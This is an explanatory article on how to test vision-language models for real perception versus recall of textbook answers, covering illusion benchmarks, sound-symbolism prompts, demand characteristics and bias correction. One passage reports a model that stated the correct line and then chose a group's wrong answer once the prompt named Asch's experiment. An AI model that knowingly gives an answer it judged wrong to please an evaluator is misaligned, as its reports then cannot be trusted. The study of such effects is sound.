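The average of 17.05% somewhat overstates the models' ability because it includes illusions with a yes-or-no question, on which guessing gives 50%, and half of these were unaltered. The models scored 50.87% on illusions overall and 23.74% on the altered ones, which implies about 78% on the originals. Without the illusions, the average over the other six kinds of picture is 11.4%. The 1,392 images consisted of 464 different pictures, each in three sizes.

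A wrong count can also mean that the model failed to see a thin extra leg. Vo and colleagues tested this by removing the background or replacing it with something unfamiliar. Accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of answers giving the usual count fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12%. Correct answers made up about half of that difference, and different wrong answers made up the rest. Recognizing the scene therefore caused some of the errors, but poor counting caused others.

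An expected answer can also come from the picture itself rather than from memory. Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of circles or marks per cell increases regularly towards the centre, then changed one cell. No model could have learned facts about these grids, yet 43.45% of the answers gave the number that would fit the surrounding pattern.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 16 newer models and 554 pairs of pictures. They mostly kept the numbers small to make counting easy, and people answered 97.5% of the questions about altered pictures correctly. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, and in 77% of their errors on altered pictures they gave the usual number. They still did better on altered pictures than the models Vo and colleagues tested, though the two sets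 of pictures differ.

In these tests, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models recognised the subject from the picture. They gave the usual answer in 64–67% of cases when the researchers removed a part, but in only 22–36% when they added one. A study that only removes parts would therefore make models seem more dependent on memory than one that only adds them. Results also depend on the subject of the images. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the usual answer to 84.5% of counting questions about altered images, but to only 14.5% of questions about industrial images.

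### VI-Probe: 27 illusions with matched controls

A low score on altered images may only mean that the model is bad at noticing differences. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, addressed this by making the same alterations in images without the inducers. Their test, VI-Probe, covers 27 illusions: 11 of size or length, seven of brightness or colour, and nine of orientation. They made 870 original images by varying irrelevant features such as colour, and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen.

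The table describes the four main versions of an image, using the Müller-Lyer figure as the example. The last column gives GPT-5's accuracy over all 27 illusions.

| Version | Lines | Arrowheads | Correct answer | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | equal | present | same | 91.72% |
| Perturbed | unequal | present | different | 4.45% |
| Original control | equal | absent | same | 96.55% |
| Perturbed control | unequal | absent | different | 52.24% |

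Reversing a Müller-Lyer figure changes only the arrowheads, while perturbing it keeps the arrowheads and makes the lines actually differ in length. People see the equal lines in an original image as different, so a correct answer to that image is the opposite of a human-like one. If GPT-5's 91.72% comes from memorization, the memorized fact is the textbook one that the lines are equal.

Sun and colleagues asked two opposite questions about each image, such as "Are the two lines the same length?" and "Are the two lines different in length?". A model that always answers yes contradicts itself, and it never gets both questions right. The researchers reported four shares:

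- *Polarity-flip consistency* is the share of images for which the two answers are opposite, as they should be.
- *Polarity-flip accuracy* is the share for which both answers are correct.
- *Coherent but wrong* is the first share minus the second. In these cases the answers fit together, but both are false.
- *Template fixation* is the share for which the model gives the same answer to both questions, which is 100% minus the consistency.

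Across all image types in this part of the study, GPT-5 answered consistently for 92.32% of images and correctly for 61.24%, so its answers were coherent but wrong for 31.08%. Its errors therefore mostly did not come from misreading the question. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions for 46.82% of images, so its errors reveal little about how it sees the figures. The accuracies in the table above also count an image as correct only when both answers are correct.

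### What the ratio R measures

To separate the effect of the illusion from ordinary difficulty, Sun and colleagues divided the change in accuracy on illusions by the change on controls:

R = |original − perturbed| / |original control − perturbed control|

For GPT-5 the changes are 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 points and 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 points, so R is 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97. The researchers interpret a value above 1 as a sign that memory overrides what the model sees, a value near 1 as competition between the two, and a value below 1 as a sign of weak vision in most cases.

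A simpler explanation for GPT-5's scores would be that it tends to answer "same" whatever the image shows. Asking opposite questions doesn't expose this tendency, because a model can consistently say yes to "same" and no to "different". For 25 of the 27 illusions, the correct answer to the original image is that the two things are the same, or that the lines are straight, parallel or aligned. If every illusion had the same number of images, a model that always answered this way would score 92.6% on the originals and 7.4% on the perturbed images. GPT-5's scores of 91.72% and 4.45% are close to those figures.

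The controls rule out a constant habit of answering "same". Suppose a model answers "same" for a share h of all images, whatever they show, and is right about the rest. It is then right about every original and about a share 1 − h of the perturbed images, so its accuracy falls by h. Its accuracy on the controls falls by the same amount, so R is h/h = 1. To reproduce GPT-5's scores on perturbed images, h would have to be about 48% for the controls and 96% for the illusions, so something about the inducers roughly doubles the tendency to answer "same".

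A high R could come from memory of the figure or from a tendency to answer "same" whenever a comparison is difficult. Removing the arrowheads or surrounding circles doesn't show which, because it makes the figure both less recognisable and less crowded. A better control would keep the clutter but destroy the familiar figure, for example by scattering the same arrowheads around the lines.

Sun and colleagues found some further evidence that models answer from memory. They showed models only the inducers and asked the usual question. With the Müller-Lyer figure, all the OpenAI and Google models always answered that the missing lines were equal. But the arrowheads still mark where the lines would begin and end, so a model could compare the gaps.

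The Ebbinghaus figure is a stricter test. It has two equal discs, one surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones, so removing the discs leaves nothing to compare. When the discs were removed, GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini still always answered that they were the same size, while the two Gemini models did so for 18% of images and the other models never did. Recall is the most plausible explanation for the two GPT-5 models' answers. That explanation is less certain for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose R of 1.30 is also above 1.

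Another problem with R is that its absolute values hide whether accuracy fell or rose. On the illusions, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose by 5.14 points, from 45.52% on original images to 50.66% on perturbed ones, while its accuracy on controls fell by 22.24 points. Its R would still be 0.23 if its accuracy on the illusions had fallen by 5.14 points instead. The low value does not indicate weak vision either, since Haiku's average accuracy on the controls was the second highest of the 15 models. Sun and colleagues recognise this and describe Haiku as relying on the current image.

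Subtracting the two changes, with their signs, keeps the direction:

S = (original − perturbed) − (original control − perturbed control)

S is positive when the inducers shift answers towards "same", the textbook answer for nearly all the originals, and negative when they shift answers towards "different", as they do in people. Sun and colleagues do not use this measure, but it can be calculated from their figures.

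| Model | Original | Perturbed | Original control | Perturbed control | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 96.55 | 52.24 | 1.97 | +43.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52 | 20.90 | 92.07 | 50.17 | 1.30 | +12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 88.97 | 49.17 | 1.01 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.03 | 23.93 | 88.28 | 19.14 | 0.54 | −32.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 83.79 | 61.55 | 0.23 | −27.4 |
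| GPT-5-Nano | 46.21 | 47.41 | 55.86 | 66.14 | 0.12 | +9.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (size illusions only) | 19.83 | 66.94 | 94.21 | 53.31 | 1.15 | −88.0 |

The results for GPT-4o-mini, one of four older models that Sun and colleagues tested separately, show that R can be misleading. Its R of 1.15 would suggest memory, but it answered only 19.83% of the originals correctly. Without inducers, it answered 94.21% of equal pairs correctly, so it didn't generally answer "different". The inducers made it call equal things different, as people do. Sun and colleagues attribute its better score on perturbed images to visual analysis unaffected by memorised patterns, but this doesn't explain why it did so badly on the originals. Either an illusion-like effect or a tendency to answer "different" whenever inducers are present would explain both scores. Testing it on reversed images and asking which line is longer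 could distinguish between these explanations.

R also depends on how well a model does without the inducers. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so R can't exceed 100 divided by the fall on the controls. That limit is 2.26 for GPT-5 but only 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which rarely detects real differences even in the controls. A model with poor vision may therefore depend heavily on memory and still have a low R.

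Averages over 27 illusions also hide large differences between them. Qwen3-VL-235B had an overall R of 0.81, but it answered correctly on 99% of perturbed Müller-Lyer images and 0% of perturbed Ebbinghaus images.

### Changing the image by degrees

A graded series of images provides more information than a single alteration. With the Müller-Lyer figure, the researcher can lengthen one line in small steps, once with arrowheads and once without, and find where the model's answer changes in each series. A model that relies on the remembered answer should keep answering "same" with arrowheads at differences well beyond the smallest one it detects without them. If the arrowheads affect how the model judges length, the point at which it judges the lines equal should shift, and swapping the arrowheads should reverse the shift. A model with poor vision should need a large difference in both series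 before its answer changes.

VI-Probe has ten levels of alteration, and Sun and colleagues measured the level at which people noticed the change about 95% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy on perturbed illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every level, which is consistent with the model repeating a remembered answer. But its accuracy on the perturbed controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger, even though a larger difference should be easier to see. Until someone explains this drop, these results across levels are weaker evidence about memory than the results with the inducers alone.

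As a simpler safeguard, Watanabe gave some control images a real difference of 10% to check that the models could detect a difference of that size.

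## Standard and informed instructions

New words and altered figures prevent a model from answering by remembering a particular stimulus, but the instruction may still reveal what the researcher is looking for. An informed instruction is the standard instruction plus a statement about the effect being tested. Loakman and colleagues compared the two for sound symbolism and found that the added statement sometimes made the answers more human-like. This gain has several possible causes, some of which don't involve an association the model already had.

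### One added sentence

The shape task used the 50 generated pictures of spiky and rounded things. For the size task, the researchers had the image generator DALL-E 3 draw the same 25 things, once tiny and once huge, with something else in each picture to show the scale. The names in the shape task were Kiki/Bouba and six new pairs, such as Kalika/Mabobe and Penape/Gunogu. The names in the size task were Sapir's Mil/Mal and six new pairs that also differ only in the vowel, such as Zil/Zal and Weel/Waal. For size too, the majority choice of ten human raters counted as correct.

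The standard prompt named the object in the picture, asked "which name would you most likely assign" to it, listed the two names and requested only the decision. The informed prompt added one sentence at the start. For shape, the sentence related the task to sound symbolism, defined as a link between a word's sound and "associations with its physical attributes". For size, it used the term "Magnitude Symbolism" and mentioned a word's "association with size and scale". Neither sentence revealed which name belonged to which kind of object.

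The models were gpt-4-vision-preview, gemini-pro-vision and three sizes of LLaVA-1.6. They date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) has since used recorded speech to run the bouba-kiki test on eight speech language models. Comparing two instructions is still a useful design, but the results here show how hard such a comparison is to interpret.

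| Names | GPT-4, standard | GPT-4, informed | Gemini, standard | Gemini, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiki/Bouba | 86% | 88% | 60% | 63% |
| Six new shape pairs | 47.0% | 48.2% | 49.3% | 57.3% |
| Mil/Mal | 50% | 76% | 58% | 75% |
| Six new size pairs | 60.3% | 76.5% | 52.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-4's standard averages in this table are calculated from its results for the separate pairs and differ from the averages printed in the paper (47.83% for shape and 58.50% for size). LLaVA stayed near 50% in most conditions, largely because it tended to choose the first name, so the rest of this discussion omits it.

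GPT-4 scored 86% on Kiki/Bouba without any hint but only 47% on the new shape names, as would be expected if it had learned the published result for those two words. Mil/Mal is also a published pair, yet GPT-4 was at chance on it until the prompt mentioned the effect. Fewer texts discuss Mil/Mal, and its syllables have other associations, such as millilitres and the "mal" in "malnourished".

### Do the models understand the link?

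Loakman and colleagues concluded from the size results that the models "fundamentally understand the relationship between sound and perceived size". On this view, the models attended to other aspects of the pictures until the prompt directed them to size. The conclusion is plausible for some pairs of names, but the experiment can't establish it.

The two informed prompts are not equivalent. The size prompt names the dimension that matters, while the shape prompt mentions only "physical attributes", which could include colour or texture. This clearer hint may explain the larger gain for size and part of the evidence that size symbolism is easier for models than shape symbolism. It does not explain everything, because GPT-4 already scored 13 points higher on size than on shape under the standard prompt, and Gemini gained almost as much on shape (8.0 points) as on size (9.7).

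The results for single pairs are also noisy. Even if all 100 answers behind each percentage were independent, two percentages near 50% could easily differ by up to 14 points by chance. Of the 24 changes for new pairs in GPT-4 and Gemini, 15 are within the 95% range for chance differences. That number would rise to 20 if the second answer to each picture added no information to the first. Comparing the two instructions picture by picture could detect smaller changes, because the same pictures appear in both conditions.

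For a claim about new names in general, the variation between pairs matters more than the number of pictures. The average change over six pairs has a 95% interval of

mean change ± 2.57 × (standard deviation of the six changes) / √6

There is reasonable evidence that the informed prompt helped with size, but not much that it helped with shape. On size, GPT-4 gained 16.2 points, with an interval from about 0 to 33. That interval is wide because the changes ranged from −4 for Dil/Dal to +35 for Zil/Zal. Gemini's gain on size was smaller but more even, with an interval from 1 to 18. On shape, Gemini gained 8.0 points, with an interval from about −4 to +20.

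The human raters had information that the models lacked, so even the standard condition was not quite the same task for both. Each rater worked through a form that mixed spiky birds and beds with rounded ones, and could easily notice that the researchers had varied shape. A model received one picture per prompt, and nothing about a single spiky bed indicates that its outline should matter more than its colour. But the raters never received the informed sentence, so the informed scores compare models that had been given the definition of the effect with people who had not.

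### Attention, recall and compliance

There are three ways to read a gain under an informed instruction:

- *Attention.* The instruction gives more weight to the relevant feature, such as the outline, and a link that the model already has between spelling and shape does the rest.
- *Recall.* The name of the effect brings up a learned description, for example that people associate the vowel in "mil" with small things, and the model applies it to the new names.
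- *Compliance.* The instruction indicates which answer the researcher wants, and the model gives that answer even if it would otherwise choose differently.

Only attention supports the claim that the model has an association of its own. The causes can also combine. Loakman's informed prompts didn't state which names go with which objects, so a model could comply only if it already knew the direction of the effect, from memory or from an association.

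The shape results for the six new pairs allow a rough comparison of these readings. The table orders the pairs by agreement among the human raters (Fleiss' kappa).

| Names | Raters' kappa | GPT-4, standard | GPT-4, informed | Gemini, standard | Gemini, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penape/Gunogu | 0.627 | 29% | 22% | 38% | 26% |
| Tiki/Giba | 0.655 | 43% | 36% | 49% | 50% |
| Kitaki/Gugagu | 0.670 | 47% | 43% | 41% | 54% |
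| Hatiha/Bodubo | 0.706 | 47% | 52% | 61% | 78% |
| Kalika/Mabobe | 0.716 | 58% | 66% | 43% | 63% |
| Zaki/Umbu | 0.753 | 58% | 70% | 64% | 73% |

Under the informed prompt, GPT-4's scores rose for the two pairs that were above 50% and fell further for three of the four that were below it. If the prompt had made GPT-4 recall the textbook rule and apply it, all six scores should have moved towards 100%. The average distance from 50% grew from 8 points under the standard prompt to 14.5 under the informed one, so the instruction seems to have strengthened the preferences GPT-4 already had, including the wrong ones. This is more consistent with the prompt directing GPT-4's attention to the effect than with it prompting recall. If so, directing attention to the effect did not reveal a human-like association. For Penape/Gunogu, GPT-4 gave the rounded name to spiky things in most cases under the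 informed prompt.

GPT-4's scores also rise in the same order as the raters' agreement, under both prompts. Spelling may explain part of this. "Penape" contains an n, which Alper and Averbuch-Elor class as a round consonant, and "Giba" contains the sharp vowel i, so these two pairs have a weaker contrast. GPT-4 may therefore respond to some of the same spelling features as people do. But this pattern was found after the fact, in six pairs whose kappas differ little, and a weaker contrast should bring a score closer to 50%, not down to 22%. Loakman and colleagues suggest that the names had other connotations in the training data.

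The size results look more like recall. The raters agreed poorly on Zil/Zal (kappa = 0.245). If raters and pictures were equally consistent throughout, a single rater would have picked the usual name only about 75% of the time. GPT-4 went from 58% to 93%, which is more consistent than people are and suggests that it applied a rule. However, the same vowel rule covers Dil/Dal, where GPT-4 went from 55% to 51%. "Dal" is also a lentil dish, which may have interfered, but there are too few pairs to tell.

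### Demand characteristics

Psychologists met the same difficulty with people. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that participants try to work out what an experiment is meant to show and then tend to behave in a way that confirms it. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that convey the hypothesis, including the instructions, the laboratory, the procedure itself and rumours about the study. For example, if participants take the same test before and after a treatment, they will realise that the researcher expects a change.

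Orne used informal trials to illustrate how far this cooperation goes. Acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour and were then told to do five push-ups typically asked "Why?". Those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically responded to the same instruction by asking "Where?". Other participants spent hours adding rows of random digits, even when a card told them to tear up each finished sheet. In one of Orne's earlier studies, the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis.

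A later experiment tested the cues without the treatment. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, water and a sandwich. One group signed release forms and had a red "panic button", as in studies of sensory deprivation. The other group had no button, and the researchers told them they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the two groups differed in the direction expected from sensory deprivation, although neither had undergone it. Six of these differences were significant at the lenient 10% level.

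Training to follow instructions could produce similar behaviour in a model, even though a model has no stake in the success of an experiment. The parallel is useful mainly because the controls that Orne proposed can be adapted to models. In one of these, the pre-experimental inquiry, the researcher explains the procedure to people who do not take part and asks them what it is supposed to show. With a model, the researcher can give the whole prompt, without the picture, in a separate conversation and ask what result the experimenter expects.

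Orne also used simulators, people who had not received the treatment but were told to act as if they had. In Orne's hypnosis studies, some simulators who couldn't be hypnotised deceived trained hypnotists. For a model, the researcher could replace the picture with the words "a spiky bird" and ask which name a typical participant would choose. If the answers match those given to the pictures, pair by pair, knowledge of how people answer would be enough to explain the result. As with Orne's simulators, this would show only that the cues could have produced the effect, because a model with a real association might give the same answers.

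Orne suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious. Participants who became fully aware of what the researcher expected tended to shift their answers in the opposite direction to be honest. An informed instruction is about as obvious as a cue can be, so it may not always push a model towards the expected answer.

### Prompts that separate the readings

Loakman's informed sentence named the effect, defined it, mentioned a dimension in the size task and made the prompt longer. A better test would add these elements one at a time. The table gives possible sentences for the shape task and the expected change in the share of congruent answers if a gain comes from only one of the three causes.

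| Added text | Example | Attention | Recall | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension only | "Consider the outline of the object." | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Effect name only | "This task is about sound symbolism." | Little change | Rises | Rises only if the model knows the direction |
| False version of the effect | "People give names with k and t to rounded objects." | Stays above 50% | Stays above 50% | Falls below 50% |
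| Irrelevant text of equal length | "This picture belongs to a larger set of images." | No change | No change | No change |

The irrelevant text provides the baseline, since any extra sentence may affect the answers. The researcher should test every version with the same pictures and names, in both orders. The size task needs the same set of prompts, with the dimension named or left out in the same way. Otherwise, a difference between the shape and size results may again come from the wording.

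Comparing a model's answers after a true and a false statement of the effect also gives an estimate of how much the statement itself contributes. Suppose a model gives 85% congruent answers after the true statement and 25% after the false one. If the two statements shift the answers equally in opposite directions, each shifts them by 30 points, and the model would give 55% congruent answers without either. A model that follows the false statement may still have an association, but one too weak to outweigh a single sentence in the prompt.

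Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how naming an experiment affects language models' answers, without using images. One task was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant picks the line that matches a reference line after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the group in roughly 37% of such trials. The open model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt described a routine group task, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment. It typically gave the correct line in its written answer and then chose the group's answer. Since the model had clearly not misjudged the lines, this is strong evidence that it was complying with the experiment's known result.

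Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment. When the prompt also described one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony, it conformed in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8% when Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols. This drop suggests that the model was recalling the specific experiment. The result supports using an informed instruction and new material in the same design, because the 46.2% alone would look like a successful replication.

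Other effects changed differently when the prompt named them. People tend to prefer a sure option when a choice is worded in terms of gains and a gamble when it is worded in terms of losses. In gpt-oss-120B, this framing effect was almost absent until the prompt named it. The difference between the two wordings then rose from 2 to 62 points in the textbook scenario and from 2 to 79 in an invented one. Since the effect was larger in the invented scenario, the model can't simply have repeated a remembered result, though it may have applied a general idea of what such experiments show. Naming the effect barely changed anchoring, where a number mentioned beforehand pulls an estimate towards it. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model unaffected by the name of one effect will be unaffected by the name of another.

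Bose also proposed giving the model the wrong label, such as calling a conformity task an anchoring experiment, but that study did not include this test. A model should still behave as it would in a conformity experiment if it recognises the task, but not if it follows the label. Most of Bose's results come from a single model, with one textbook scenario and one invented scenario per effect, so the contrast between effects needs repeating with other models and scenarios.

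### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Researchers can also write instructions meant to suppress recall. In VI-Probe, Sun and colleagues added a long passage to the system prompt, the part of the input that sets general rules for the model. They told the model to judge only what is visible, set aside world knowledge and "not rely on typical patterns or expectations". They also told it to weigh the evidence for "equal", then for "not equal", and choose the better fit.

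With the informed instructions, GPT-5's accuracy on the 11 illusions of size and length fell by 84.3 points on original images, where the compared items are equal, and rose by 64.0 points to 65.95% on perturbed images, where they differ. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis, and take the 65.95% as proof that GPT-5 could see the differences all along.

| Model | Original images | Perturbed images | Change in the average |
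|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.35% → 14.05% | 1.98% → 65.95% | −10.2 points |
| GPT-5-Mini | 89.26% → 60.33% | 6.78% → 41.40% | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.69% → 58.68% | 22.98% → 51.24% | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.33% → 38.84% | 41.07% → 63.97% | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.21% → 65.29% | 2.23% → 22.89% | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.57% → 38.02% | 17.36% → 30.66% | +19.9 |

The average of the two accuracies better measures whether a model can tell equal from unequal. If an instruction makes a model switch from always answering "same" to always answering "different", the two scores swap and the average stays at 50%. GPT-5's average fell from 50.2% to 40.0%, so the instruction did not help it tell the two kinds of image apart. It mainly replaced one favoured answer with the other. Most of the other models in the table also gained accuracy on one kind of image and lost it on the other,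 but by smaller amounts. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved on both kinds, but from a very low level.

On the control images, which lack the inducers, GPT-5 still judged all the equal pairs correctly after the instruction, and its accuracy on unequal pairs rose only from 59.92% to 65.37%, so the instruction did not simply make it answer "different" to everything. The measure S from the previous section, which compares the illusions with their controls, went from +56.3 to −86.5. The inducers had pushed GPT-5 towards "same", the textbook answer, but after the instruction they pushed it towards "different", the answer people give. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could have reported that GPT-5 is immune to the illusions or strongly subject to them, depending on which prompt it was.

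Under the same instruction, GPT-5 recognised equal sizes perfectly without the inducers, so the switch to visual analysis does not explain why it failed on the originals. Perhaps the inducers distort its estimates of size, as they do in people, and memory of the textbook answer normally hides this. Or GPT-5 may still have recognised the figures and treated the warning against "typical patterns" as a hint that the usual answer was wrong. This would resemble the overcorrection Orne described in people.

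Splitting the instruction in two would help to decide between these explanations. One version would only require a careful comparison, and the other would only tell the model to disregard what it knows about such figures. If the second version alone produces most of the change, the instruction probably worked as a hint. Asking the model which of the two items is larger would also help, because a model that merely rejects the answer "same" has no reason to choose the one that looks larger to people. Watanabe used a finer gradation, testing 25 illusions with eight levels of instruction.

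### Added questions

Researchers often add a question to check that the model has understood the picture, but this question can change the answer they want to measure. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a version of the director task in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*. In the original task, a "director" asks a participant to move an object such as "the small candle", and the participant can see an even smaller candle that the director can't. Choosing the hidden candle counts as a failure to take the director's perspective.

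In the version for models, numbered blocks stood on a table, and a partition hid the largest one from the director, who asked the model to "move the largest block". The researchers used 160 scenes and repeated each prompt five times per scene. Some prompts first asked which blocks the director could see, and the others left out only this question.

The added question increased how often six GPT models chose the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points. The rate for gpt-5.6-terra rose from 3.6% to 91.9%, even though its answers about what the director could see were mostly correct. The rate rose 17 points for Qwen3.8-27B and showed no clear change for Grok 4.6 and Muse Glimmer-30B. A researcher who had used only the longer prompt would have concluded that gpt-5.6-terra can identify what the director sees but can't use that information.

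Guo and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Asking how many blocks were on the table had little effect (at most 5.4 points) on the five GPT models given this question. Telling the models which blocks the director could see also had much less effect than asking them. The best explanation is that the first question changed how the models interpreted the second. After a question about the director's view, "Which number will you move?" may seem to be about the model's own view. When the researchers changed it to "Which number does the director want you to move?", the six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 76 points less often.

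Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning supports this. With the added question, "the largest block" was interpreted as the largest in the model's own view in 39% of its reasoning texts, compared with 12% without the question. In 318 of its 334 choices of the hidden block, the reasoning included a statement that the director couldn't see that block. Such reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the answer, but here it agrees with the effect of the rewording. When the prompt stated that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and refers only to visible ones, fewer than 1% of replies combined a correct report of the director's view with a choice of the hidden block.

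The direction of such an effect is hard to predict. Guo and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which asking first what the director could see raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. In a bouba-kiki test, the obvious check is to ask whether the object is spiky or rounded. If this question comes before the model chooses a name, it also acts as a dimension-only hint, so the condition is no longer standard. The check needs a separate conversation, because three GPT models still chose the hidden block 28 to 95 points more often when the added question came in an earlier turn of the same conversation.

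The study also supports using irrelevant text as a baseline. An irrelevant sentence explaining that a computer program had drawn the picture reduced one kind of error in gpt-6-luna by 13.3 points. Even with identical prompts, the share of hidden-block choices in gpt-6-sol varied by up to 8.1 points between batches run at different times, about as much as Gemini gained from the informed prompt on new shape names. Guo and colleagues therefore compared only conditions collected together in random order. A study of standard and informed instructions should do the same, so that a change in the model or the service between sessions isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording.

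## Removing position bias and label bias

Even a neutral instruction has to list the options in some order, and that order can decide the answer. The LLaVA models that Loakman and colleagues tested favoured the first name listed. Averaged over both orders, the largest model, with 34 billion parameters, scored exactly 50% with a kappa of 0 on all seven pairs of shape names under the standard instruction. The 7-billion-parameter model did the same on five pairs, while the 13-billion-parameter model's scores ranged from 38% to 58%.

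If a model guessed randomly and independently between the names, the probability of exactly 50 congruent answers in 100 would be about 8%, and the probability of this happening for all seven pairs would be about two in 100 million. A model that always picks the first name scores 50% every time, so the score points to a strong habit. It doesn't rule out an association, because a strong enough habit would produce the same score with or without one.

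Scores slightly above 50% are also hard to interpret. With the informed instruction, the 34-billion model reached 57% on Kitaki/Gugagu. If 50 pictures are each shown twice, a score of 57% means that pictures with two congruent answers outnumber pictures with none by seven. The counts could be seven and zero, which would be fair evidence of an association, or 20 and 13, which would be hardly any evidence. Researchers should report both counts along with the average.

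The human raters always saw the two names in the same order, so position may have influenced them too. *GYROval* cites survey research in which people favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. When raters are divided on a picture, a fixed order can change the majority answer, which then counts as the correct answer for the model. It can't make raters treat spiky and rounded pictures differently.

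### Separating association, position and label

A simple formula shows how these influences combine. The log-odds of an answer with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and positive above that. Let L be the log-odds of choosing the spiky word, such as "kiki":

L = l + s·x + b·o

Here x is +1 for a spiky image and −1 for a round one, and o is +1 if the spiky word comes first and −1 if it comes second. s is the association, b is the position bias, and l is the label bias towards the spiky word.

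Counterbalancing means using every combination of image and order equally often. The table gives the four combinations, with an example in which s = 0.5, b = 3 and l = 0.

| | Image | First word | Log-odds of the spiky word | In the example | Congruent word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | spiky | spiky | l + s + b | 3.5 | 97.1% |
| L₂ | spiky | round | l + s − b | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| L₃ | round | spiky | l − s + b | 2.5 | 7.6% |
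| L₄ | round | round | l − s − b | −3.5 | 97.1% |

Adding and subtracting the four rows recovers all three quantities:

s = (L₁ + L₂ − L₃ − L₄) / 4

b = (L₁ − L₂ + L₃ − L₄) / 4

l = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄) / 4

In the example, s = (3.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 3.5) / 4 = 0.5. Because there are four measurements and only three unknowns, we can also check the formula. If it holds, (L₁ − L₂ − L₃ + L₄) / 4 should be close to 0. A value clearly different from 0 means the association is stronger in one order than in the other.

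If the congruent word always came first, this model would score 97.1% and seem to have a very strong association. But a model with the same position bias and no association would score 95.3%. Averaging over both orders removes this false effect, but also most of the real one. The average is only 52.3%, whereas the same association would give 62.2% without position bias.

With 100 independent answers, a score of 52.3% would be about one standard error above chance, and 62.2% would be two and a half. Label bias masks an association in the same way. With s = 0.5, l = 2 and no position bias, the model chooses the congruent word for 92.4% of spiky images and 18.2% of round ones, an average of 55.3%.

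The remedy is to convert each percentage to log-odds before averaging. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a real case of masking in a quiz without images. Researchers showed GPT-6 Luna four nearly identical descriptions of a place and asked which appeared word for word in a public dataset. The model chose the first option in 97% of queries. Each original description took every position in turn, so the model chose the original in only 26.1% of queries, close to the 25% expected by chance.

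When the researchers averaged GPT-6 Luna's probabilities over the four positions, the original was the most probable option for 47.2% of the places. The figure was the same for unpublished descriptions, so it reflects some feature of the wording and not memory. Still, anyone who only counted the model's choices would have concluded that it had no preference for the originals.

### Reversed images and the measure D

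Comparing responses to a spiky image and a round one cancels a fixed preference, even if the options always appear in the same order. With the spiky word first, the log-odds of choosing it are l + b + s for the spiky image and l + b − s for the round one. Half the difference is s, whatever l and b are. Testing with the round word first is still useful because it separates l from b and shows whether s stays the same.

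Illusion experiments often allow a third answer, such as "same", which complicates the calculation. Watanabe therefore counted only the answers that named a side:

D = congruent / (congruent + opposite)

The counts combine the normal and reversed images. Suppose a model ignores the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer figure and says "top" in a share p of the answers that name a side. If "top" is congruent for the normal image, "bottom" is congruent for the reversed one. The congruent shares are then p and 1 − p, which average to 0.5 for any p. This holds whether the model favours the top of the picture, the word "top" or the first word in the list.

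This calculation assumes that the model names a side equally often for both versions. If it names a side for 60% of normal images and 30% of reversed ones, and that side is always "top", the pooled D is 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67. Computing D for each version and averaging the two values gives the correct 0.5.

The rotating-snakes illusion, a still pattern that seems to turn, illustrates how D works. Claude Haiku 5.5 named the same direction whichever way the pattern should have seemed to turn, and its D was between 0.50 and 0.53 under a neutral question. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with thinking switched on, reached 0.99. A value well below 0.5 would mean that the answers depend on the image but tend to be the opposite of people's.

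Position bias can mask an effect in D, just as it can in a simple average. In the example with s = 0.5 and b = 3, D is 0.523. A high D is good evidence that answers follow the image, but a D near 0.5 is weak evidence that they don't, unless the researcher also shows that the position bias is small.

### Left and right

When a model chooses which of two shapes matches a word, their positions in the picture can also influence its answer. In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), researchers showed two models 100 pairs of images with the instruction "Describe the image". Both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and AIN, a model trained further on Arabic, described the left image first in 97% of cases. Since Arabic is read from right to left, the researchers suspect that the tendency comes from the visual part of the model. However, a model that tends to describe the left image first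 may not also tend to choose it.

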